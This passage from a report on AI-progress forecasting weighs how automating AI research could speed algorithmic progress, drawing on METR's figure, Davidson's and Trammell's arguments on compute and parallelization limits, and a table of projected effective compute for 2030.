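They then reran the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulated histories that matched the new figure. In those, the median date for an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 gave later dates, because it implies slower growth than in most of the simulations. Simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

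The February date depends on the model's assumption that better software multiplies training compute by the same factor at every scale. The match with METR's figure doesn't test that assumption, since gains that depend on scale and gains that don't were both available while Anthropic's runs were growing.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious, treating METR's assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate research but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate. If compute were already a severe bottleneck, extra labour could not have doubled the pace while compute grew at its old rate. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, and much of the progress may still depend on larger training runs. METR found no obvious bottleneck ahead, which is some evidence against this. Even without further acceleration, Davidson expects full automation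 to make AI progress 2 to 3 times as fast.

#### Better use of experiments

Faster coding helps less if researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI developers working on the programming tool Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. That suggests AI is helping them write difficult code, but not that they discover better training methods four times as fast.

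Choosing better experiments would help more directly. In *TasteVal*, for example, Claude Opus 5.0 got more from its experimental compute when it reasoned for longer.

If AI researchers chose experiments well enough to get the same results with half the compute, the effect in the experiment-compute calculation for 2030 would be the same as doubling experiment compute. Algorithms would improve 8.6-fold over four years instead of 5.4-fold if compute otherwise stayed flat. This assumes that the methods they found keep their value in training runs of 10^27 FLOP or more.

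### Limits to working in parallel

Automation would allow an enormous increase in the number of researchers, but they can speed up progress only if they have different useful things to do at the same time. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard models ignore this limit. The models include diminishing returns to extra researchers, but they still allow arbitrarily fast progress if there are enough researchers. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to build and test one round of improvements before starting the next.

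AI research has two limits of this kind. Many experiments consist of steps that must happen in order, so extra chips allow more experiments but don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to divide up tasks, learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies of the same model tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

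In Trammell's model, whether automated research leads to an explosion depends on how quickly the tools for dividing and combining research improve. If they improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual threshold for r still applies. If they improve more slowly than the supply of researchers grows but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without starting a continuing acceleration. An r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion in this model.

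The first limit is more serious if gains depend on training scale. Researchers can run thousands of small experiments at once, but they may need to test a method that helps only in the largest runs at close to that size. If such a run takes three months, they can complete at most 16 in sequence over four years, no matter how many AI systems work on the research. If researchers could extrapolate reliably from small runs, they would avoid much of this delay.

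Nobody has measured how tight these limits are. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as making nanoGPT training more efficient, to find the group size at which extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools could then show whether that size changes.

### Four years at twice the pace

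Suppose automated research doubles the pace of algorithmic progress from the end of 2026. Developers then achieve in one year what used to take two, so a threefold yearly gain becomes ninefold. If gains depend on time alone, the algorithmic gain over four years rises from 81-fold to 6,561-fold.

If gains depend only on training scale, the faster pace changes nothing, because only larger runs can make the existing methods more valuable.

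The table shows effective compute in 2030 as a multiple of the 2026 training run's, assuming raw compute doubles each year. In the experiment-compute row, researchers get twice as much progress from the same experiments.

| What drives the gain | Old research pace | Twice the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 1,296 | 105,000 |
| Even mixture of time and training scale | 432 | 3,888 |
| Experiment compute, β = 1 | 272 | 528 |
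| Training scale alone | 144 | 144 |

The largest figure is 9 times the smallest at the old pace and about 730 times the smallest at twice that pace. Automated research therefore makes the cause of past progress matter much more to a 2030 forecast.

In the experiment-compute row, doubling the pace of research only about doubles the result, because faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Research would have to keep getting faster for algorithms to keep improving ninefold every year. Automation could keep speeding it up without more compute if r were at least 1.

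METR's estimate implies that algorithmic progress is even faster than ninefold a year, because it covers overall capabilities, which also depend on raw compute. On the old trend, effective compute grew 12-fold a year, with a factor of four from raw compute and a factor of three from algorithms and data. If capabilities rise steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling their pace requires 144-fold growth a year. With raw compute still growing fourfold, algorithms and data would have to contribute a factor of 36. A factor of nine would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast, which matches METR's lower estimate, the one that includes models from all developers.
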